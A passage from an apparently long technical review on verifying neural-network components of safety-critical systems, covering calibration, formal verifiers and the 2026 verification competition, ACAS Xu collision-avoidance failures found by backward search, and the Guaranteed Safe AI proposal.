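These fields help only if their values are accurate, and the uncertainty estimate usually comes from the learned component itself. Engineers check the estimate by testing calibration, which means checking that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. A network can pass this test overall but fail it under conditions that matter. Suppose 80% of the test images show daylight and 20% show night, and the network always reports 90% confidence. If it is right for 97.5% of the daylight images and 60% of the night ones, it is right for 90% overall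 and passes. But it is wrong for 40% of the night images, four times the error rate implied by its reported confidence.

Zheng and colleagues point to a statistical method called conformal prediction, which can set different error bounds for different states. In the basic version, engineers measure the network's errors on examples it has not trained on and choose a bound that covers, for instance, 95% of them. New errors will stay within the bound about 95% of the time, provided the new cases resemble the examples. Separate bounds for day and night would reveal the problem above, but only if engineers thought to separate them. Because all these figures depend on the model and its data, the agenda treats contracts as versioned documents that engineers must revise whenever the model, the training data or the operating domain changes.

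Explicit interfaces also take work to write. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from a network's internal numbers, which people can barely inspect, to formal symbols with unambiguous meanings, which people often have to specify by hand. Positions and speeds suit the formal end because they have units and engineers can measure them independently. "Harm" has no unit, so a contract can require the model to output a harm score between 0 and 1 without defining what a score of 0.3 means.

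### Replacing the network with its error rates

A contract specifies what the learned component must achieve, but Watson and colleagues note that it cannot give the probability of failure when the component does not meet the contract. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that kind of probability for the taxiing aircraft. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of measured error rates, then used a probabilistic model checker to compute the probability that the resulting system reaches a given state.

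The method first divides the aircraft's possible positions and headings into a small number of cells. Engineers then run the network on images whose true cell is known, and count how often it reports each cell. The table of counts is a confusion matrix. If C(s, y) is the number of images from true cell s that the network assigned to cell y, the estimated probability of that report is

α(s, y) = C(s, y) / (total number of images from cell s)

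The controller turns the report y into a steering command g(y), and f, the model of the aircraft's motion, gives the next cell. The probability of moving from cell s to cell s′ is therefore the sum of α(s, y) over all reports y for which f(s, g(y)) = s′. The calculation does not use the network's internals, so it works for a network of any size.

A toy version has two cells, "near the line" and "off to one side". Near the line, the network is right 95% of the time and the aircraft stays there. If the network is wrong, the aircraft moves off to one side. From there, the network is right 80% of the time and the aircraft returns. If it is wrong again, the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The chance of leaving within two steps is 5% × 20%, or 1%. Within 20 steps it is about 17%. Most single errors do no harm because the next report is usually right and the aircraft returns, but a long journey has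 many chances for two errors in a row.

Păsăreanu and colleagues used 11,108 images to measure the real network's error rates. They also analysed a runtime guard that filters out images on which the network seems unreliable, and 82.1% of the images passed it. Their result assumes, as they state, that the images are representative of what the aircraft will meet in operation and that conditions will not shift later. The model checker's arithmetic is exact, but it cannot test that assumption.

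The follow-up by Watson and colleagues shows how much the assumption matters. They divided Boeing's images into bright and dark and built a separate table for each. Among bright images taken near the centreline with the aircraft parallel to it, the network classified 964 correctly and reported 44 as angled to one side. Among dark images taken in the same position, it classified 499 correctly and reported 621 as angled to that side, so the controller would usually have corrected an error that did not exist.

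They then calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline during two stretches of 20 steps each. The figures below are worst cases for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting near the centreline and parallel to it.

| Lighting in the two stretches | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
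| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The controller is the same in every row. The pooled figure is about ten times too high for a bright taxiway and little more than half the figure for a dark one. It applies to a taxiway where the light changes at random from one step to the next, so a bright image soon follows a dark one and the aircraft can recover. On a real taxiway at dusk, the image after a dark one will probably be dark too.

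Separating the lighting conditions corrects this error only for lighting. Within each condition, the model still treats the network's mistakes in successive images as independent once the aircraft's cell is known. Dirt on the lens would violate that assumption, as would the aircraft's own shadow, which caused failures in the earlier simulator tests.

An operator may not know in advance how often the light will change. Watson and colleagues therefore prove a rule for sequences in any order. Suppose engineers can find a set of starting conditions from which every type of stretch has a failure probability of at most ε, and after which a surviving aircraft again satisfies those conditions. The probability of failure over k stretches is then at most

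1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

With ε = 3%, the bound for ten stretches is about 26%. The true figure may be lower, because the rule assumes the worst case in every stretch. The bound covers any mixture of the conditions engineers have measured. To include fog, they would first have to collect images of a taxiway in fog.

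## Formal verification of the learned component

Formal verification of a neural network aims for a proof that covers every input in a stated set, which is a stronger result than a measured error rate. To produce the proof, the verifier analyzes the network's weights instead of only recording its outputs.

### The query

A verifier takes a trained network f, a set of permitted inputs and a condition on the outputs. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write the property as

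x ∈ D_in ⇒ f(x) ∈ D_out

The verifier either proves the condition for every input in the set, finds a counterexample (an input in the set whose output breaks the condition), or runs out of time. A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of something false, and complete if it always finds a proof or a counterexample when given enough time. More than a dozen verifiers exist, and they share VNN-LIB, a language for writing properties, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025).

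The best-known property is robustness. For a given image c and a small number ε, it requires that

‖x − c‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f gives x the same label as c

The left side usually means that no pixel value changes by more than ε. With ε = 2/255, each value may change by up to 2 in either direction on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so there are about 5³⁰⁷², or 10²¹⁴⁷, allowed versions of a single picture, far too many to test.

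### Bounding the output

Consider a network with one input and two hidden units:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose x can be any number from −1 to 1, and the property to prove is that y is at most 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation tracks the range of each unit separately. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but useless here, because 2 is more than 1.5. No input actually gives 2, since both units depend on the same x and cannot both equal 1, but the method does not account for this dependence.

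Splitting on the sign of x recovers it. If x is zero or more, the second unit is zero and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or less, the first unit is zero and y = −x, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

Straight lines can give the same answer without a split. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. These two lines add up to 1, so ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1. Linear bound propagation applies this idea to whole networks. It bounds each unit above and below with a line, then combines the lines layer by layer to bound the network's output in terms of its input. The lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1, since ReLU(z) ≥ αz, and the better tools search for the slopes that give the tightest result.

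The lines do not always suffice. Take two more units:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2 ReLU(−x − 0.5)

This function has two peaks, each 0.5 high. The best bound these lines can give over the whole interval is 1, but when the interval is split at x = 0, they give exactly 0.5 on each side.

### Splitting, and what it costs

A branch-and-bound verifier computes bounds and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, either by taking a unit that could be on or off within the input set and treating each state separately, or by cutting the range of an input in half. It then bounds each smaller problem and splits again wherever the bounds are still too loose to prove the property. Many tools also search for counterexamples by adjusting an input step by step towards a violation.

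Once every unit's state is fixed, the bounds can be exact, so the method eventually finishes. But with *n* undecided units, it may have to check 2ⁿ cases. Units that stay on or stay off throughout the input set do not need to be split.

Nobody knows a method that avoids this growth in every case, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose inputs a, b and c stand for statements, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(b − a − c) equals 1 if the clause "a or not b or c" fails and 0 if it holds. The expression a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero rules out fractions. A network can compute one total for the clause units and another for the fraction checks. Some input makes both totals zero exactly when some assignment makes every clause true, so a verifier that decides whether such an input exists also decides whether the puzzle has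 a solution.

Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of clauses can all be true, is the standard NP-complete problem. Anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Searching for a counterexample in a ReLU network is also NP-complete. NP-completeness describes the worst case, though, and many practical cases are much easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) includes 100 encoded satisfiability problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

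### The 2026 competition

The competition's main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150 points. The organisers then scaled the scores so that every benchmark (a family of related instances) counted equally.

α,β-CROWN came first of 13 tools, as it had in the competition reported in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second, solving 3,108.

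A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple used only counterexample search and linear bounds, with no splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs. Proving that there is no fault usually requires more elaborate methods than finding one, which often takes little more than a good search.

The results below are for α,β-CROWN.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Total instances |
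|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Image generator with a distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 21 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 45 |
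| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 200 |

When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties, run times ranged from seconds to days and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

Benchmark designers choose the instances, so the overall 94% does not measure the share of useful properties that a verifier could prove about an arbitrary network. For the vision transformers, the designers removed instances that a basic method could already prove and those with easily found counterexamples. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but this benchmark could hardly expose a false proof because the designers had removed nearly all instances with counterexamples. ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere.

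### Why the number of parameters misleads

α,β-CROWN proved every property of the 138-million-parameter classifier but only 62% of the transformers' properties, even though the classifier has about 2,000 times as many parameters. Much of the difference comes from the set of inputs each property covers. If the set contains a single image, verification means running the network once, however large the network is. If the set is very small, nearly every unit stays on or stays off for all the inputs in it, so the network behaves almost like a single linear formula. Some of the classifier's properties allow only one pixel to change.

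The image generator in the table has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier can also split the input ranges into small pieces. For a network with 3,072 inputs, halving each range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

Some of the proved sets are physically tiny. The MetaRoom benchmark covers indoor object recognition from a moving camera, and the winner solved 99 of its 100 instances. But the benchmark only permits camera movements on the order of 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A robot that rolls forward one centimetre moves about a thousand times farther than the proof covers.

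Larger sets of inputs take more computing time to verify, and networks trained for them are less accurate. One benchmark uses classifiers trained to make proofs easier. One of these networks, trained on CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes) for changes of up to 2/255, labels 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier can prove that the label stays correct under every such change. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 labels 57.2% correctly, and the provable share is 35.5%.

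Memory is another constraint. Standard bound propagation has to fit all its matrices on one processor, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026), which borrows methods from large-scale model training to spread the work over several. This helps with big matrices but does not tighten loose bounds.

### Language models

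The competition's vision transformers belong to the same design family as language models, but they have two or three layers and label only about 60% of images correctly. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters. That is fewer than the image classifier above, but large open models now have around a trillion.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that verifiers do not yet scale to the whole of GPT-2. They computed bounds for parts of single layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of attention, the operation that moves information between words, in GPT-2's first two layers. Attention multiplies two quantities that both vary with the input, and the straight lines that verifiers use as bounds fit such products poorly. The bounds loosen from layer to layer until they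 are too wide to prove anything.

Ladner and Althoff propose verifying a model block by block. A prover would show that every output of one block falls inside the input set assumed for the next, then chain these results from the first block to the last. The sets they can handle are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2.

Text also makes the input set harder to define. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten pieces. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every text in the set, so a proof covering every text needs a set with a compact description, such as a grammar. Ladner and Althoff use the versions of one sentence produced by swapping words for synonyms. The property may turn out to be false over such a set. In their tests, replacing a single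 word with a synonym changed the model's predicted next word in 21% of cases.

Engineers can instead verify a small network attached to a language model. The competition's safeNLP benchmark has two classifiers of about 4,000 parameters each, one to recognise people asking whether they are talking to a robot and one to recognise medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. The designers draw a box around the numbers for a sentence and its rephrasings, and ask whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. These proofs do not cover the language model. A new rephrasing may also fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not match any possible sentence.

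### Real numbers and the program that runs

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after every operation. Manino and colleagues illustrate the difference with SoftSign, a function used in some networks:

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

In exact arithmetic, the function never decreases as x increases. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but a slightly larger input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994. A proof that the function never decreases is therefore mathematically correct but doesn't hold for the program.

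An error in the eighth decimal place rarely matters by itself. If the true maximum is 1 and the limit is 1.5, rounding will not push the result past the limit. Such errors are dangerous when a proof holds only by a narrow margin, or when millions of them accumulate in a large network. Manino and colleagues cite work showing that these discrepancies can invalidate many verifiers' safety proofs, and an attacker can search for the inputs where this happens. The earlier method for comparing a trained network with its installed copy bounds the difference only on test images, so it cannot show that a proof about every input also holds for the installed program.

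A more direct approach is to verify the program itself, including its rounding, with tools made for ordinary software. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 short programs, which ranged from single functions to networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, and left the rest undecided. Some network verifiers also account for rounding. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, does so when it runs on a conventional processor.

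The verifier is also software in the trusted base. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. A counterexample can easily be checked by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check, so researchers want verifiers to output a proof that a smaller program can check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker and proved it sound in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. The competition's organisers hope to require these proofs eventually.

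### The specification nobody can write

Even with faster verifiers and exact treatment of rounding, engineers would still have to work out what to prove. ACAS Xu's inputs describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, so an engineer can express "the other aircraft is far away and slower" as ranges of numbers. But a camera image consists of brightness values, and an engineer can't express "a pedestrian is ahead" as ranges of those values.

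Verifying that a network recognises pedestrians would require a property of the form "for every image that shows a pedestrian, the network reports one". Somebody would have to define "shows a pedestrian" in terms of pixels, as with the runway in the taxiing network's contract. That definition would itself be a pedestrian detector, so the network would not be needed.

Robustness avoids the difficulty by starting from an example image and requiring only that the label stay the same for nearby images, so a network that labels every picture "empty road" is perfectly robust. Certifiers can also require the starting label to be correct, but a person has to supply the correct label for each image. The proof then covers only that image and its near-copies. A pedestrian who takes one step changes many pixels by far more than 2/255, and the car will meet pedestrians who appear in none of the examples.

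Some benchmarks use a second network to describe the inputs. In the image-generator benchmark, a trained generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance under conditions set by four other numbers, and the verifier checks that another network estimates the distance correctly. "A vehicle 20 metres away" is then defined precisely as whatever the generator draws for that request. The competition's version of the taxiing system also replaces the camera with a generator, and α,β-CROWN solved all 60 of its instances. Such a proof covers far more varied scenes than a proof about small pixel changes, but how closely the generator's pictures match real ones has to be measured.

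### Two claims of impossibility

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) starts from the same gap and concludes that safe machine learning is logically impossible. Yao argues that developers use learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task, yet teaching a system to be safe requires examples that only a complete list could supply. The premise is fair for pedestrian detection, but the conclusion does not follow, because a safety requirement can be much simpler than the task, as with Boeing's 1.5-metre limit.

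Two of the theorems Yao uses to support the argument bear directly on verification. One is that checking whether a system is safe on every input is coNP-complete. This is correct, and it is equivalent to the NP-completeness result, since a system is safe exactly when it has no counterexample. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no verification method can be fast on every network. Proofs about particular networks are still possible, and α,β-CROWN produced 1,982 of them.

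Yao extends the result to systems that are allowed to fail occasionally, but only for tolerances below the smallest error rate a faulty system could have. If a system takes m yes-or-no inputs, all equally likely, that smallest rate is 1 in 2ᵐ, so the extension covers only tolerances that permit no errors. Yao nevertheless applies it to a tolerance of one in a billion for complex systems. The theorem covers that tolerance only when m is 29 or less, and a computer can then test every input, since there are at most about 537 million. For larger systems, three billion random trials without an error would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, provided the inputs are drawn from the distribution that defines the rate.

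Yao answers that average error rates give little assurance when a capable system or an attacker seeks out the rare failures. This is a good reason to want guarantees that cover every input, but the theorem still does not apply to tolerances that permit some errors.

The other theorem states that safe networks have "measure zero" among all possible networks, so that a random choice of weights would never produce one. The proof sketch assumes that a small change in weights can make a safe network unsafe, which is true only of networks already at the edge of safety. The two-unit network from earlier is a counterexample. Multiplying each of its four weights by any number between 0.8 and 1.2 keeps y at or below 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, within the limit of 1.5. The networks produced this way fill a region of positive volume. Yao's own experiment is also evidence against the theorem, since 0.372% of 50,000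 randomly chosen policies met its safety threshold.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes a claim that would hold even with unlimited computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan encodes an input, the system's output and the policy as one string x, and writes P(x) for "the output obeys the policy". The theorem says that for any sound formal system there is a limit beyond which it can prove no statement of the form

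P(x) and K(x) > n

The proof is a version of an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose the formal system could prove such a statement for a very large n. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and print the x in that statement. The program needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number n, so its length is far less than n. But if the statement is true, no program that short can print x, which is a contradiction.

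The theorem is correct, but it shows that the formal system cannot prove that x is complex, and the policy plays no part in it. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above some level of complexity. This does not follow, because a verifier has to prove only P(x), that x satisfies the policy. If the policy caps a steering command at ten degrees, the verifier only has to compare one number with ten, even if the camera image is millions of bits of highly complex noise. More generally, if a program can check a policy, then a formal system able to follow that program's steps can prove compliance in every compliant case. Hasan's proposed remedy, attaching a proof to each output, also assumes that those proofs exist.

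The theorem applies to single input–output pairs, but network verification proves a property of a whole set at once. For example, the two-case argument that y is at most 1 covers every number from −1 to 1, including those with a billion random digits.

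## From a verified component to a safe system

In the competition run by Ladner and colleagues, verifiers have proved most of the properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Yet Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found that the same networks can steer an aircraft into a collision. The two results are consistent because each proof covers one answer from one network, while a collision depends on a long series of answers, the code that acts on them and the movement of two aircraft.

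### How the prototype worked

ACAS X is a family of systems that detect a likely mid-air collision and advise a manoeuvre. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can advise turns. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how engineers produce the advice. A program works backwards from the moment of collision through a simplified, probabilistic model of two aircraft. It assigns a large penalty to a collision and small penalties to giving, strengthening or reversing advice. It then stores the expected result of every manoeuvre in every situation in a large table. In flight, the system looks up its situation and advises the manoeuvre with the best expected result.

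The ACAS Xu table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which worried engineers because certified aircraft computers have little memory. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues report that 45 small networks trained to approximate the table need less than 3 megabytes. Designed code connects these networks to the aircraft. Once a second, it does the following:

1. It calculates the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, and both speeds.
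2. It picks a network according to the last advice given (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine possibilities).
3. It compares the network's five scores and issues the advice with the lowest: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong one at 3 degrees per second.

This code is short enough to review line by line.

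### What the single-step proofs cover

One of the ten properties in *Reluplex* is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is about 500 metres straight ahead and flying towards the drone, with both aircraft faster than 1,050 km/h. Katz and colleagues proved this for 42 of the networks.

At those speeds, the aircraft meet in less than a second. The strongest turn would move the drone about 7 metres sideways in that time. The system exists to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally after losing vertical separation. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, the advice that the proof guarantees comes far too late to help.

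Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties "only sanity checks". A network can also violate a property without being dangerous. Another of the ten properties required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed for 35 networks, but *Reluplex* describes this as acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their last advice.

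The two kinds of claim have different forms:

component: x ∈ D_in ⇒ f(x) ∈ D_out

system: s₀ ∈ S ⇒ sₜ ∉ U for every t, where sₜ₊₁ = W(sₜ, c(sₜ))

Network verifiers check properties like the one in the first line. In the second, sₜ is the state of both aircraft after t seconds, including the last advice. S is the set of starting states and U is the set of near-collisions. The function c is the control code together with all the networks it calls, and W is a model of the world that gives the state one second later. A proof of the second claim has to cover the repeated application of c and W for as long as the encounter lasts.

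### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran tried to prove the system claim under assumptions that made the proof as easy as possible. The sensors are perfect, the drone follows advice exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A safety proof under these assumptions would provide little evidence of safety in real flights, where pilots hesitate and intruders turn. But a collision under them is much harder to dismiss, because it cannot be attributed to sensor error or an unpredictable intruder.

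Their method starts from the near-collisions:

1. Divide all near-collision states into small cells. The first attempt used about 1.27 million.
2. For each cell, calculate exactly where the two aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last advice.
3. Round those earlier states to a coarse grid and run the networks on the rounded values. Keep only the states in which the system would really have given that advice.
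4. Repeat from the states that remain.

The system is not yet active when the aircraft are more than 18.5 kilometres apart. If a chain of states ending in a near-collision can be traced back to such a distance, then some encounter that starts safely ends in a near-collision. If no chain goes back that far, the system is safe, provided that it rounds its inputs as the analysis does.

Rounding leaves a finite number of inputs, so the search only has to run the networks, not bound their outputs. It therefore works for a network of any size, as long as the system has few inputs. But the rounding itself might cause a failure, so Bak and Tran replay each failure on the original system. If the replay is safe, they make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this process ends with either a safety proof for the rounded system or a real failure of the original one.

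### The collisions it found

The first search usually found a failure in less than a minute, and replays on the original system confirmed that the failures were real. Bak and Tran describe four failures in detail, and the last two came from later searches with restricted speeds.

| Drone's speed | Intruder's speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 154 km/h | 1,221 km/h | The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the drone was too slow to get clear |
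| 125 km/h | 1,207 km/h | The system turned a safe drone into the intruder's path |
| 1,058 km/h | 1,315 km/h | The system kept advising right turns, although stopping them in the last few seconds would probably have avoided the near-collision |
| 122 km/h | 428 km/h | The advice switched from left to right late in the encounter |

In the second case, the intruder approaches from behind, and the drone is already moving away from the intruder's path. Their starting positions and speeds imply that the aircraft would have passed about 1.3 kilometres apart if the drone had flown straight on. But the system began to advise right turns when the intruder was still 16.6 kilometres away. Over the next 54 seconds the drone turned through almost 90 degrees and ended up 77 metres from the intruder.

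The fourth case concerns how the code represents direction. Angles run from −π to π (−180 to 180 degrees), so both ends of the scale mean "directly behind". As the intruder crossed that direction, the number passed to the network jumped from one end of the scale to the other, although the aircraft had hardly moved. At the same step, the advice changed from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran think the jump probably caused the near-collision, though they have not established this. Both numbers were correct and within the permitted range, so a contract that fixed only the units and the range would have accepted them. A more useful contract would also require the same advice at both ends of the scale. Engineers can test this requirement without a model of flight.

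Since many of the failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran next tried to prove safety for fast drones only. They succeeded for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, or about 1,100 to 1,320 km/h. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes on a large server. They found the third failure in the table just below that range, between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

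This proof covers very little of what a real system needs. The standards that later defined ACAS Xu cover speeds up to 600 knots, about 1,110 km/h, so the proved speed range overlaps with theirs by less than 15 km/h. The proof also applies only to the rounded system. Engineers could make it apply to the aircraft by adding the rounding step to the control code, but this would make the advice slightly worse. Bak and Tran suggest this trade-off could be attractive for certification.

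### What 150 million simulations missed

Developers had tested a neural version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. To see what a test of that size can find, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million under their own ideal assumptions, choosing positions, headings and speeds at random. They did this once for aircraft at the same altitude and once for aircraft whose altitudes were converging.

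| | Same altitude | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average near-collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest drone in a simulated near-collision | 496 km/h | 376 km/h |
| Fastest drone in a near-collision found by backward search | 967 km/h | 1,058 km/h |

An average of 0.07 means about seven near-collisions in 150 million encounters. At least 93 of the 100 batches therefore had none, so a team that ran a single batch would most likely have concluded that the system was safe when altitudes were changing.

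The backward search found the failure with an intruder flying at 428 km/h, an ordinary speed for an aircraft. The same-altitude simulations also found near-collisions, but only with intruders flying faster than about 1,000 km/h. A designer relying on those simulations might reasonably have concluded that only extremely fast intruders were dangerous.

Simulation can estimate how often failures happen in real traffic, which the search does not measure. To do this, testers have to draw encounters from realistic traffic instead of sampling evenly from all possible encounters. Developers judge collision-avoidance systems largely by comparing the risk of collision with and without them. According to the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues, simulations suggest that TCAS, the system that airliners carry today, cuts this risk by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft has it. A system that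 does well on this measure can still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as in the second case above.

### Collision avoidance since the prototype

Bak and Tran analysed networks that imitate an early version of the table, so the networks' failures are not evidence about the system that regulators and industry later standardised. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) dates the ACAS Xu standards to December 2020. The 2025 review describes the logic of ACAS X as a numeric table and treats compressing it with neural networks as research. It also lists two newer versions for unmanned aircraft, ACAS sXu and ACAS Xr.

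Memory remains a problem. Christensen and colleagues put the requirement at 4 gigabytes or more, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes. They propose a "Safety Net", which combines a small network with a list of every table entry that the network gets wrong. The control code checks the list first and runs the network only if the situation is not on it. The result matches the table at every grid point even if the network is poor, because a less accurate network only needs a longer list. For a simplified version of the turning system, the networks were right for 99.65% of the entries on average, and the whole Safety Net took less than 5 megabytes.

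This guarantee is unusually strong for a learned component, and it is possible because the table is a complete specification. The guarantee does not cover values between the grid points, which real sensors will report. The simplified system also fixes both aircraft at a single speed. Each of its parts has 53,792 grid points, compared with an estimated 1.2 billion for the full standard. A perfect match with the table shows that the component is correct, but the safety of the aircraft still depends on how good the table's advice is over a whole encounter.

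### Putting the parts together

If the parts have suitable contracts, engineers can prove the system claim without searching every encounter. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) gives the example of a car that must stop at red lights. The contract for the control code and the vehicle is that the car stops within three seconds if the network reports red. The contract for the network is that it reports red if the light is red. Together, these imply that if the light is red, the car stops within three seconds. Engineers can use a different tool to prove each contract.

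The second contract is harder to prove. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose proving it only for regions around known examples, an approach they used to prove 177 regions of various kinds for the ACAS Xu networks. The system proof doesn't cover images outside the proven regions, so they add a runtime guard that detects such images and takes a safe action.

Local contracts of this kind would not easily have prevented the collisions above. In the red-light example, one correct report is enough to stop the car. In the second collision, the drone received 54 pieces of advice in a row, each for a modest turn, and only their combined effect was dangerous. A contract could forbid the dangerous turns, but its writer would first have to work out where each series of turns leads.

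Even a partial proof at the system level can be useful. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) analysed the 45-network design for two aircraft at fixed speeds and the same altitude. Its method follows the aircraft continuously instead of checking once a second, and deliberately overestimates where the aircraft could go. After about 12 days, it had proved 90.3% of the possible starting states safe. The others may be safe too, since an overestimate can include collisions that could never happen. The paper suggests that the control code include a monitor that switches to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in one of the unproved states.

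### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want system-level guarantees for AI in general, including systems more capable than people. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and several specialists in formal verification. David Dalrymple was then at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the public funder behind a research programme on similar lines called Safeguarded AI. The proposal has three components:

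- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society would settle the tolerable level of risk through collective deliberation.
- The verifier produces a guarantee, which anyone can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

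Bak and Tran's analysis is a small example. Their world model is the set of equations for two aircraft, their specification is the 500-foot limit, and their verifier is the backward search.

The case for the proposal rests on the weakness of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade as they understood the theory better. The comparison is evidence that theory helps, but the designer of a general AI assistant would have to model people, companies and computer networks rather than the loads, materials and weather that a bridge designer models.

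Writing the specification is also difficult. The paper gives the example of a system that never takes an action that may plausibly harm a person. It acknowledges that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally, though theoretical proposals exist, and suggests using several specifications at once or learning them from data. A learned specification would bring back the problem with LeCun's cost module, in which a network's mistakes about harm become part of the rule that is supposed to prevent harm.

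### The gap between model and world

The proposal's most demanding condition is that the world model cover every future effect that matters to the specification. When unsure, modellers should include too much rather than too little. For two aircraft, this means allowing for anything the intruder might do, as Julian and Kochenderfer did in part. They analysed simplified, open-source collision-avoidance systems and let the intruder turn at up to one degree per second in either direction. They could still prove safety when they also included pilot delay and sensor error. When they loosened the limits on the aircraft's movements far enough, near-collisions became possible again.

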